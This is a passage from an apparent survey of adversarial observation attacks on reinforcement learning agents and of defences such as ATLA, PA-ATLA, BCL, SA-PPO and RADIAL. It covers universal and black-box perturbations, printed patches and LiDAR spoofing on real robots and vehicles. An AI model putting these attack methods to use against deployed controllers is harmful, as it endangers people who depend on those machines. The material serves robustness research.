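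An iterative version of FGSM did no better than the one-step version, although extra steps usually help an attacker who has the victim's weights. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the stand-in. Outside games, *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also used an imitator to attack a power-system controller without access to its weights.

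The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* needs only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, about 6,000 steps in all, and the recordings need not come from the victim. Its aim is to make the controller break safety rules, whatever happens to the reward. The attacker trains three networks:

1. A substitute policy practises in a similar environment.
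2. A scoring network learns to tell the substitute's states from those in the safe recordings, and gives the substitute's states higher scores.
3. A prediction network learns from the recordings what each action leads to.

At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation that would make the substitute take an action leading to a high-scoring state, then applies the same perturbation to the victim. Fan and colleagues tested this attack on simulated cars and drones, with 15 combinations of task and budget. In 12, it caused more safety violations than every other attack with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also outdid attacks that used the victim's own critics. The attack requires an environment to practise in, so recordings alone are not enough.

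Aircraft and drones can announce their position and velocity in unencrypted radio messages called ADS-B. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) points out that an attacker could use these messages to imitate a drone's navigation policy.

### Working between two frames

Simulators pause while the attacker computes, but in a live environment the attacker must finish before the next frame. An Atari game shows 60 frames per second, or one every 16.7 milliseconds. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, subtracted the agent's response time from the time between frames, which left the attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame in Pong and 8 in two MuJoCo tasks.

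FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds in Pong, well within the gap between frames. Ten-step PGD on the same computer would take roughly ten times as long, which is about the whole gap. Finite differences are far too slow. Even if each query took a tenth of a millisecond, 14,112 sequential queries would take 1.4 seconds.

Another problem with FGSM is that it computes a perturbation for all four of the frames an Atari agent reads together. The agent has already stored the first three when the fourth arrives, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory to change them. Tekgul and Marchal observe that an attacker with that power would not need adversarial perturbations.

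A universal perturbation avoids both problems because the attacker computes it before the game and adds it to every observation. Kos and Song's trick of reusing a perturbation for ten frames works on the same principle. Tekgul and Marchal's method has four steps:

1. The attacker records one episode and copies the victim's network.
2. The attacker keeps the states in which the agent's preferences among actions vary more than average, since the choice of action probably matters more there.
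3. The attacker adds the current perturbation to each saved state. If the agent's action does not change, the attacker finds the smallest extra change that alters it, adds this to the perturbation, and trims the result to the budget.
4. The attacker repeats the third step until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the saved states or the number of passes reaches a limit.

One version, UAP-S, uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames, while another, UAP-O, uses the same pattern for all of them. The table compares attacks with a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, on DQN agents. The times are for Pong.

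| Attack | Preparation | Time during play | Return in Pong | Return in Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21 | 34 |
| FGSM | – | 1.3 ms | −21 | 0 |
| Averaged gradient, computed during play | – | 5,300 ms | −20 | 2.0 |
| Averaged gradient, computed beforehand | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms | −21 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 | 4.0 |

The universal perturbations did nearly as much damage as FGSM and took about a fiftieth of the time during play. With a budget of only 0.004, UAP-S cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of three games and three training methods.

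Pan and colleagues devised the version that computes an averaged gradient during play, using the first frames of an episode, and applies the resulting perturbation to all later frames. They classed it as a real-time attack. Tekgul and Marchal disagree because the game would have to pause for several seconds or the attack would start about 100 states late. A late start may matter little in a long episode, but the agent could finish a short one before the attack begins.

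Universal perturbations were less effective on the simulated robots, where Tekgul and Marchal needed budgets of about 0.2, several times the usual size. Their attack lowered the critic's estimate of the state's value, but they acknowledge that this does not necessarily lead to a bad action.

Their attacker also needs the victim's network. Pan and colleagues showed that an attacker can do without it by averaging gradients estimated from the victim's outputs. With ten frames and a budget of 0.05, the TORCS agent's reward fell from 571 to 9.4, but the estimates took about 141,000 queries. A version with adaptive sampling used fewer queries and still cut the reward to 28.7. With a budget of 0.005, it also cut the reward from 6 to −9 in Pong and from 3,061 to 1,844 in Hopper, but only from 43 to 27 in Enduro, and it had no effect on HalfCheetah.

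### From simulators to real machines

Nearly all results so far come from simulators, where the attacker edits the numbers that the program passes to the policy. On a real machine, an attacker who wants to change every pixel slightly needs access to the data between the sensor and the policy. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images by radio to a server, which returns the actions over a separate channel. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) criticises most norm-bounded attacks for requiring this kind of real-time access. An attacker who can also reach the commands could alter them directly, so observation attacks are most relevant where the sensor data are exposed and the commands are protected.

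*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best physical evidence that small errors can unbalance a robot. The researchers attacked ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose walking policy had been used in an underground robotics competition. Their adversary learned in simulation to falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3 degrees and to alter the speed and turning commands it received. The same attack made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, and the researchers stopped the robot just before it fell.

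The attack failed both in simulation and on the robot when the orientation error was limited to 2 degrees. It also failed if the adversary could falsify only the orientation or only the commands. An error of 3 degrees is realistic, since the robot's own estimates were off by almost that much during ordinary indoor walking. The adversary still needed live access to the robot's observations and commands. It did not need the robot's reward function, and an adversary trained only to minimise that reward did not make the robot fall.

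Two studies from 2026 also altered the data inside real robots. Fan and colleagues ran their demonstration-guided attack on a mobile robot. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) steered a wheeled robot by switching among four precomputed patterns in its camera stream, and reached the attacker's target in all 40 trials. The robot had learned by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Each pattern covered a quarter of the image, with a budget of 64/255. Their drone test was in a simulator.

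A printed pattern requires no access to the software, but it has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Pan and colleagues trained a small toy robot with DQN to drive around an enclosure without hitting the walls, then placed a printed patch in its view. Across 50 viewing angles, the robot took the attacker's chosen action 55% of the time when the researchers computed the patch using the robot's weights, and 50% when they used only its outputs. With the patch off to one side, the success rate fell to between 29% and 37%. The robot had only three actions, so a trial with a blank sheet of paper would help show how much the pattern contributed.

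Newer patch attacks mostly target vision-language-action policies. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch made a real robot fail every task tested, although the researchers had no access to its model. The researchers also note that a real robot's smoothed movements can partly offset bad decisions that would quickly cause failure in simulation. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also reports that printed patches disrupted a real robot's work.

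An attacker can also interfere with a sensor from outside. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), researchers aimed lasers at real vehicles' LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with light, and shifted the vehicles' estimated positions by more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane. The attack targeted conventional positioning systems, and an error this large is far from the small perturbations in most attacks on reinforcement learning agents.

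Controlling one sensor may not be enough if the policy uses several. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attacked a real wheeled robot that combined a camera with LiDAR. A printed floor patch made the robot misbehave in 83.5% of trials, even though its LiDAR readings were accurate. But they had corrupted the policy's training so that it would respond to such patches, which an attacker who arrives after training cannot do.

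## Does training on attacked observations make an agent robust?

Adversarial training, the most direct defence, perturbs the agent's observations with an attack while it learns. This has worked fairly well for image classifiers, but the first attempts with agents often produced policies that performed worse than undefended ones, even without an attack.

### The simple recipe and its failure

An attacker perturbs the observation at some or all training steps, the agent acts on the altered version, and an ordinary method such as PPO updates the policy from the resulting rewards. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three simulated robots in 2020. Each cell of the table gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest of five attacks.

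| Task | Ordinary training | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

A Hopper robot that stood still would earn about 1,000, so these agents had not even learned to stay upright. DQN agents that trained with half their frames under attack kept more of their skill but were no more robust. In Pong, the natural return fell from 21 to 10, and ten-step PGD still made the agent lose every point. In Freeway, the natural return fell from 34 to 25, and the return under attack stayed at 0.

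One reason this training can fail is that an attack can remove the information an agent needs to learn. If the attacker makes an agent early in training fall within a few steps, whatever the agent does, no action stands out as better than the others, and PPO has nothing to reinforce. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adds that some attacks make a task unsolvable even for the best possible policy, while attacks that are too weak do little to improve robustness.

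The early training attacks were also weak. In the 2020 experiment, the attacker looked for observations to which the critic gave a low value, an error that the same paper criticises in other attacks. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a critic attack and got working agents, so the collapse is not inevitable. Their Hopper agent learned to resist this attack, earning 2,681 under it and 2,755 without an attack. But MAD cut its return to 1,395, and a learned adversary cut it to 291, less than half the undefended agent's worst result of 636.

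Simply training on attacked observations does sometimes help. Sun and colleagues tested this in BankHeist on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. With a budget of 1/255, training on attacks that make the best action less likely raised the return under PA-AD from 436 to 704. It also lowered the return without an attack from 1,228 to 948, a loss about as large as the gain under attack.

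### Training against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), replaces the weak training attack with SA-RL, the adversary that learns by reinforcement learning. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The adversary's network stays fixed. The agent plays a batch of steps on perturbed observations, and PPO updates the agent's network.
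2. The agent's network stays fixed. The adversary perturbs observations for another batch, and PPO updates the adversary's network.

The agent and the adversary take turns training, one update at a time. When the agent learns to resist one pattern of false observations, the adversary can look for another. Both networks start untrained, so the agent doesn't face a skilled attacker before it can stand. This may be why ATLA avoided the collapse seen in 2020.

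Both the policy and its value estimates have to use the perturbed observations. The true state is available in the simulator, but Zhang and colleagues found that using it to estimate the value of the agent's actions made the agent perform worse.

### Why memory helps

If an attacker with a fixed strategy pushes a robot's body but leaves its observations alone, the pushes are just part of the environment. The agent still sees the true state and needs no memory.

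An attacker that falsifies observations creates a harder problem, even if its strategy never changes. For example, it might report a lean of 5 degrees both when Hopper leans 4 degrees and when it leans 6. The two postures may need different torques, but the agent can't distinguish them using the current observation alone. The agent's earlier observations and torques can help, because the torso's posture can't change abruptly between steps.

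Formally, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation o with some probability O(o | s) instead of seeing the state s. Here, that probability is simply the attacker's strategy:

O(ŝ | s) = ν(ŝ | s)

where ν(ŝ | s) is the probability that the attacker shows ŝ when the true state is s. The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on the whole history of observations and actions.

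For the small grid with traps described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used a program that solves POMDPs almost exactly. The resulting policy had only eight memory states, yet it nearly eliminated the effect of the attack. Such programs can't handle tasks as large as Hopper, so for the robots they used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The LSTM had 64 units and trained on sequences of up to 100 steps.

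They then compared agents with and without memory. They trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness. Each agent faced six types of attack, including 100 to 200 learned adversaries. To make the test fair, learned adversaries attacking agents with memory also had memory. The table again gives the natural return, then the return under the strongest attack. The penalty in the last row discourages the policy from changing its actions when the input changes slightly.

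| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Simple recipe, critic attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
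| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory made little difference without adversarial training. In HalfCheetah, the ordinary agent with memory did slightly worse under attack than the one without. With ATLA, memory raised the natural return and the return under attack in all four tasks. This matches the POMDP argument, since an agent that has never seen false observations isn't rewarded for learning to use its memory against them.

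In Ant, though, ATLA with memory still lost most of its return, and adding the penalty raised its return under attack from 716 to 3,765. The penalty alone, without memory or a learned adversary, reached 2,511. Ant has 111 inputs, which give an attacker many small changes to combine, so the network's sensitivity is probably a larger problem than the lack of memory. Zhang and colleagues didn't test ATLA with the penalty but without memory, so the results don't show how much memory adds to the full combination.

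Robustness can fall late in training. The Hopper agent with memory and a penalty earned a reward of 3,181 under the Robust Sarsa attack after 80% of its training, but only 2,244 at the end. The ranking of two methods could thus depend on when training stops.

### PA-ATLA: training against a stronger attacker

An agent that trains against SA-RL may learn to resist only the attacks that SA-RL finds. Sun and colleagues tested this by using PA-AD to attack the best ATLA agents, those with memory and the penalty. In Ant, PA-AD cut the return from 5,359 to 220.

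They then used PA-AD as the training adversary and called the result PA-ATLA. PA-AD needs the victim's weights, which the defender has during training because it owns the network.

| Task | ATLA: no attack | ATLA: SA-RL | ATLA: PA-AD | PA-ATLA: no attack | PA-ATLA: SA-RL | PA-ATLA: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
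| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Each agent outscored the other against the adversary it had trained with. ATLA led by 71 to 243 points against SA-RL, while PA-ATLA led by more than 1,000 points in every task against PA-AD. PA-ATLA was more robust in all four tasks when each agent was judged by its score under the attack that damaged it more. The difference was smallest in Hopper, where PA-ATLA scored 1,529 and ATLA scored 1,232.

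The gain was less clear in BankHeist. With a budget of 1/255, PA-ATLA earned 862 under PA-AD, and an agent trained with a smoothness penalty earned 836. That difference is well within the variation between episodes. With a budget of 3/255, the two agents earned 757 and 644.

A stronger attacker might lower PA-ATLA's scores in turn, and in 2026 Andam and colleagues re-tested agents of this kind with far more attackers.

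### Starting with small perturbations

A curriculum starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. For adversarial training, the obvious version starts with a small budget and raises it in steps. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (Wu and Vorobeychik, 2022) found that this works poorly for DQN agents. One unlucky training run can produce a bad agent, and every later phase then starts from that agent.

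Their method, bootstrapped curriculum learning (BCL), trains several candidates in each phase:

1. Start with an agent that already withstands a small budget. Wu and Vorobeychik used RADIAL-DQN, which trains with output bounds and was robust up to 3/255.
2. Raise the budget by 1/255 and train from the current agent several times.
3. Score each result by adding its natural return to its average return under the new budget and the previous one. Keep the best agent.
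4. Repeat until the agent reaches the target budget. In one version, an agent that already withstands the next few budgets skips them.

The natural return is part of the score because agents with a high natural return were more stable in later phases.

They also improved the training attack. DQN keeps two copies of its network. One chooses actions, and the other, which changes more slowly, supplies the targets for learning. The attacker looks for a false observation that makes the first copy choose an action with a low Q-value, as computed by the second copy from the true state. To save time, the attacker takes a single gradient step from a random starting point and stores the perturbation so that training can reuse it.

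The table gives median results from three runs at the largest budgets tested, using the version of BCL that never skips. For each agent, the return under attack is the lowest from four gradient attacks, including two that tried 1,000 random starting points.

| Game | Budget | Single-budget training | Plain curriculum | BCL | BCL without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 25/255 | −21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
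| Freeway | 20/255 | 0 | 0 | 17.4 | 34 |
| BankHeist | 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 251 | 1,286 |
| RoadRunner | 15/255 | 0 | 0 | 6,335 | 45,815 |

BCL won every point in Pong against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 25/255, which is 25 times the usual budget. A change of that size is about a tenth of the grey scale, large enough for a viewer to see.

Some of BCL's advantage may come from its starting point, since it began with RADIAL-DQN while the other two methods began with an ordinary DQN agent. Wu and Vorobeychik also ran both curricula from the same starting point, RADIAL-DQN, using RADIAL's output bounds in place of attacked observations. In BankHeist at 10/255, the plain curriculum earned 60 and BCL earned 1,224, so training several candidates and keeping the best seems to matter.

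The best BankHeist result came from training with output bounds until that stopped working, then switching to attacked observations. Under attacks of up to 15/255, this agent earned 962, compared with 251 for BCL with attacked observations alone. Without an attack, it earned 1,215.

None of the four test attacks plans ahead, so PA-AD might lower these returns further.

### Limiting the harm

A curriculum gives every state the same budget at a given stage of training, but some states can tolerate larger errors than others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge, where badly wrong observations make an agent fall, although it can recover from the same errors in open ground. Strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to avoid it if there is another route, but if the bridge is the only route, strong attacks on it leave the agent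 with nothing to learn.

The paper's solution is to limit the harm an attack can do instead of fixing its size. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state s and action a,

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Each Q is the return the best policy can earn under one of three conditions: this attack, the strongest allowed attack, or no attack. Suppose the agent could earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one. With α = 0.6, the agent must still be able to earn at least 68 under this attack. Setting α = 0 adds no restriction, while α = 1 requires that the agent can still earn 100.

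α also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Roughly, the agent switches to a safer action if the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. With α = 0.6 this ratio is 1.5, so the agent would give up 10 points of normal return only if doing so improved the worst case by more than 15.

In practice, nobody knows the best policy for each situation, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A gradient attack determines the direction of each perturbation, and a critic estimates the return for 40 possible sizes. The method finds the largest size that meets the condition, then draws each perturbation's size at random so that only a small share exceed that limit.

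The reward-preserving attacks paper tested this on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent that could already run. Agents trained against perturbations of one fixed size were robust mainly to that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection. The reward-preserving method with α = 0.6 did better than both at every attack strength tested, and had a higher return without an attack. The evidence is thin because the main comparison covers one task, with three training runs per setting and the same kind of l_2 gradient attack used in training.

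### Replacing the adversary with a calculation

ATLA needs separate environment steps to train the agent and the adversary. It also relies on on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn only from recent experience. Off-policy methods can reuse old experience, but the adversary learns to attack the current agent, and experience from an earlier version of the agent may be misleading.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid both problems by not training an adversary at all. Their virtual alternating training uses the fact that whatever the agent loses, the adversary gains. The value to the adversary of showing s̃ in the true state s is

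−Σ_a π(a | s̃) Q(s, a)

where Q is the return the agent can expect if the attacks continue. The agent's own critic can estimate this Q from stored records, so the adversary needs neither its own value network nor its own practice. Apart from its different Q, the formula matches an ordinary critic attack.

Finding the worst observation at every step would be difficult, so the virtual adversary spreads its choices over all the observations within the budget. It favors harmful ones, but a penalty discourages it from moving too far from an even spread. Suppose three equally available observations would lead to expected returns of 10, 9 and 5. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a weight of 2, the adversary shows them with probabilities of about 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82. Reducing the weight makes the attack less like random noise and closer to the worst case.

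Nakanishi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed agent, this softened adversary's best value is exactly the negative of the agent's. They built two algorithms on soft actor-critic, a common off-policy method, and report that both were robust and sample-efficient. The approach depends heavily on the critic, since an error in its Q-values misleads both the agent and the virtual adversary.

### What the training costs

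The figures below are for a single training run unless stated otherwise. They show roughly how much each method requires, but they can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks differ.

| Method | Task | Experience used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 2 million steps |
| ATLA and PA-ATLA | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 5 million steps |
| All three | Ant | 10 million steps |
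| BCL | Atari games | 4.5 million frames per run, with many runs |
| Reward-preserving attacks | HalfCheetah | 30 million steps after ordinary training |

BCL can require by far the most training. Going from 3/255 to 25/255 in steps of 1/255 takes 22 phases, which at three runs per phase would mean 66 runs and 297 million frames. Skipping reduces the number of phases, and it improved the BankHeist result at 15/255 from 251 to 587.

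PA-ATLA takes less time to train than ATLA for the same number of steps because its adversary has fewer outputs to learn. Sun and colleagues timed the training of ATLA's adversary, SA-RL, and PA-ATLA's adversary, PA-AD, on one graphics card. In Ant, 5 million steps took 4.9 hours for SA-RL and 3.8 hours for PA-AD. In Walker2d, 2 million steps took 1.9 and 1.5 hours, respectively.

PA-AD is also less sensitive to its training settings than SA-RL. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each adversary in Walker2d, where the undefended agent normally earns a return of about 4,500. With SA-RL, only one combination brought the return below 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. With PA-AD, about a fifth brought it below 2,000. A defender who picks poor settings for SA-RL may therefore train the agent entirely against an almost harmless adversary.

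These advantages matter most when training is short. After 5 million steps in Ant instead of 10 million, PA-ATLA still earned 2,403 under the PA-AD attack, compared with 220 for ATLA after the full 10 million. But PA-ATLA's natural return was only 3,991, compared with 5,469 after full training, so the extra steps mostly improved its performance without an attack.

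## Can a penalty during training keep the policy steady?

Adversarial training needs an attacker, and a learned attacker needs its own practice in the environment. Robustness regularisation leaves the training episodes unattacked and adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · penalty

The penalty grows when a small change to an observation could change the policy's output or lower its value. The weight λ balances the policy's steadiness against its return when there is no attack.

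### How much return an attacker can take away

Zhang and colleagues justified their penalty in 2020 with a bound on the damage from the strongest attacker:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ C · D

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) is the expected return under the strongest attack. D is how far the attacker can shift the policy's action probabilities in any state, measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an attack changes the probabilities of three actions from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

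The constant in the 2020 paper was

C = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max

where R_max is the largest absolute reward for one step. In September 2026, Andam and colleagues pointed out that the proof had dropped a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first term. The corrected constant is

C = 2 R_max/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises C from 19,802 to 20,000. The error matters more for agents that discount heavily. With γ = 0.5, for example, C rises from 6 to 8.

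With γ = 0.99, the discounted steps of an endless episode add up to 100 full steps. At each step, the attack changes the agent's action with probability at most D. One changed action can lower the discounted return by at most 200, the difference between earning +1 forever and earning −1 forever. The constant is therefore 100 × 200 = 20,000.

But the total loss can't exceed 200, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.01. For a robot with a single torque, D stays that low only if the attacker can't move the centre of the bell curve by more than about a fortieth of a standard deviation. For a DQN agent, the distance in any state is either 0 or 1, so the 2020 bound is useless if the attacker can change the action in even one state.

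Andam and colleagues also replaced the largest distance over all states with an average over the states the agent visits, which is closer to what the training code computes. If an attacker can change a DQN agent's action in 0.5% of those states (with later steps discounted), the agent can lose at most 100, which is still half of the largest possible loss.

The bound is therefore a reason to make D small, but it poorly predicts what an attack will do. Zhang and colleagues didn't use C as the weight of their penalty. For PPO, they chose the weight from six values between 0.003 and 1.

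### Finding the worst observation

Such a penalty contains a maximum over every observation within the budget, which is too hard to compute exactly for a network of useful size. Gradient search, as in the MAD attack, can approximate it. Zhang and colleagues found that ten search steps were enough for their robots. Training time grew by much less than a factor of ten, because the simulator often takes most of the time. But the search may miss the worst observation, and then the penalty is too low.

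Output bounds err in the other direction. They give guaranteed limits on the network's outputs, but the limits may be wider than necessary. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer. Consider a network with two inputs, one ReLU layer and Q-values for two actions:

h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2)

h_2 = max(0, x_1 − x_2)

Q(up) = h_1

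Q(down) = 2 h_2 + 0.2

If the true inputs are x_1 = 0.5 and x_2 = 0.4, then Q(up) is 0.9 and Q(down) is 0.4. With an l_infinity budget of 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

1. x_1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x_2 between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. The sum x_1 + x_2 lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The difference x_1 − x_2 is lowest when x_1 is at its lower limit and x_2 at its upper limit, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3.
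3. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so h_1 lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and h_2 between 0 and 0.3.
4. Q(up) lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and Q(down) between 0.2 and 0.8.

No attacker within this budget can make "down" rank first, but the calculation can't show this because the two final intervals overlap. Q(up) falls to 0.7 only if x_1 is 0.4, and Q(down) rises to 0.8 only if x_1 is 0.6, so both can't happen at once. The smallest lead that "up" can have is 0.1, at x_1 = 0.6 and x_2 = 0.3. Interval propagation misses this because it treats h_1 and h_2 as independent. In a deep network, the same problem can make the intervals wider than necessary at every layer.

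According to Zhang and colleagues, interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network, but other researchers had found training with it unstable because its limits are loose. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter method that adds a backward pass and takes a few times as long as running the network. Training can also tighten the limits, since they depend on the weights and have gradients. Researchers can also use the same limits to prove that an attacker cannot change an action.

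### Keeping the output the same

Zhang and colleagues built the first penalties directly from their bound. For PPO, the penalty in each recorded state is

½ max_ŝ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

where ŝ ranges over the allowed observations. This is half of the quantity that the MAD attack maximises. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two bell curves, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that divergence. Reducing the penalty therefore also reduces an upper limit on D. The result is called SA-PPO, after the state-adversarial MDP.

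SA-DQN only has to keep the same action in first place. Its penalty in each state is

max( max_ŝ max_(a ≠ a*) [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

where a* is the action that ranks first on the true observation and c is a small margin. Once a* leads by at least c on every allowed observation, the penalty stops pushing. In the two-input network, with c = 0.05, an exact calculation would find a smallest lead of 0.1 and leave the weights alone. Interval propagation would give a possible deficit of 0.1, so training would keep pushing the two actions apart.

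Each cell of the table gives the natural return, then the return under attack. For the Atari agents, the attack was ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. For the robots, it was the most damaging of five attacks.

| Task | Undefended | Penalty by gradient search | Penalty by output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
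| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

In Pong, the agents trained with output bounds and with gradient search both won every point under attack. Output bounds protected agents better in the other Atari games. In RoadRunner, the return stayed near 44,700 under attack with output bounds, but fell from 34,032 to 20,402 with gradient search. Running PGD for 50 steps instead of 10 did no further damage to the agents trained with output bounds. In Freeway, these agents earned four points less than the undefended agent without an attack.

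In all three robot tasks, gradient search did better under attack. This is probably because a short search over a few dozen or a few hundred inputs gets close to the true maximum, so the looser output bounds only restrict the policy more than necessary. With 28,224 pixels, a search can fall much further short of the maximum.

The penalty also raised Humanoid's natural return. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training at least 15 times per task because PPO results vary widely between runs. Most SA-PPO agents did better under attack than ordinary PPO agents.

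The Hopper agent trained with output bounds scored 3,704 points without an attack, 3,443 under MAD, and only 1,236 under Robust Sarsa. The MAD result is unsurprising because SA-PPO trains the agent to limit the change in its actions that MAD is designed to maximize. Robust Sarsa searches for actions with low value, and a small change in torque can make Hopper fall.

### Penalising only harmful changes

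SA-DQN treats a switch to a nearly equal action the same way as a switch to a disastrous one. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, weighted each possible switch by its cost. Their method, RADIAL, trains on

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · adversarial loss

where κ is between 0 and 1. For a DQN agent that took action a, the adversarial loss adds up the following product over every other action y:

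Q_diff · max(0, Q_high(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + ½ Q_diff)

Q_diff is the amount by which a's Q-value exceeds y's on the true observation, or zero if it doesn't. Q_high and Q_low are the output bounds. In the two-input network, with "up" as the action taken, Q_diff is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.25), or 0.175. If the Q-values differed by only 0.01 and the intervals still overlapped by 0.1, the loss would be about 0.001.

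Overlap between actions has no direct equivalent for continuous torques, so RADIAL-PPO bounds the training loss itself. PPO raises the probability of recorded actions with a positive advantage, meaning those that turned out better than average for that state, and lowers the probability of the others. RADIAL computes the loss using the worst probability an attacker could cause for each action, which is the lowest for a good action and the highest for a bad one. The resulting loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss under any allowed perturbation.

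Suppose the output bounds place the centre of a torque's bell curve between 0.1 and 0.4, and the robot applied a torque of 0.3. If that torque turned out well, RADIAL computes its probability with the centre at 0.1, the point within the bounds farthest from 0.3. If it turned out badly, RADIAL puts the centre at 0.3, which makes that torque most likely. The agent can then lower its loss by making good actions likely whatever the attacker does.

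Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL-DQN with SA-DQN, training both with a budget of 1/255 and testing them with ten-step PGD.

| Game | SA-DQN: no attack | SA-DQN: 1/255 | SA-DQN: 5/255 | RADIAL: no attack | RADIAL: 1/255 | RADIAL: 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 27.7 | 33.2 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 |
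| RoadRunner | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |

The two methods were close at the training budget, and RADIAL's advantage was largest at five times that budget. RADIAL also trained faster, even though it used the loose interval method, taking 17 hours in total compared with 35 for SA-DQN on the same hardware.

RADIAL's Freeway return rose slightly under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues take such results as a sign that PGD is a weak test, since it is designed only to change the agent's action, and the new action is sometimes better. Their undefended A3C agent also kept 31,040 of its 34,420 points in RoadRunner under attack at 1/255. They suspect that its network design and greater randomness in training made it resistant, which would mean that RADIAL explains only part of the robustness of their defended A3C agents.

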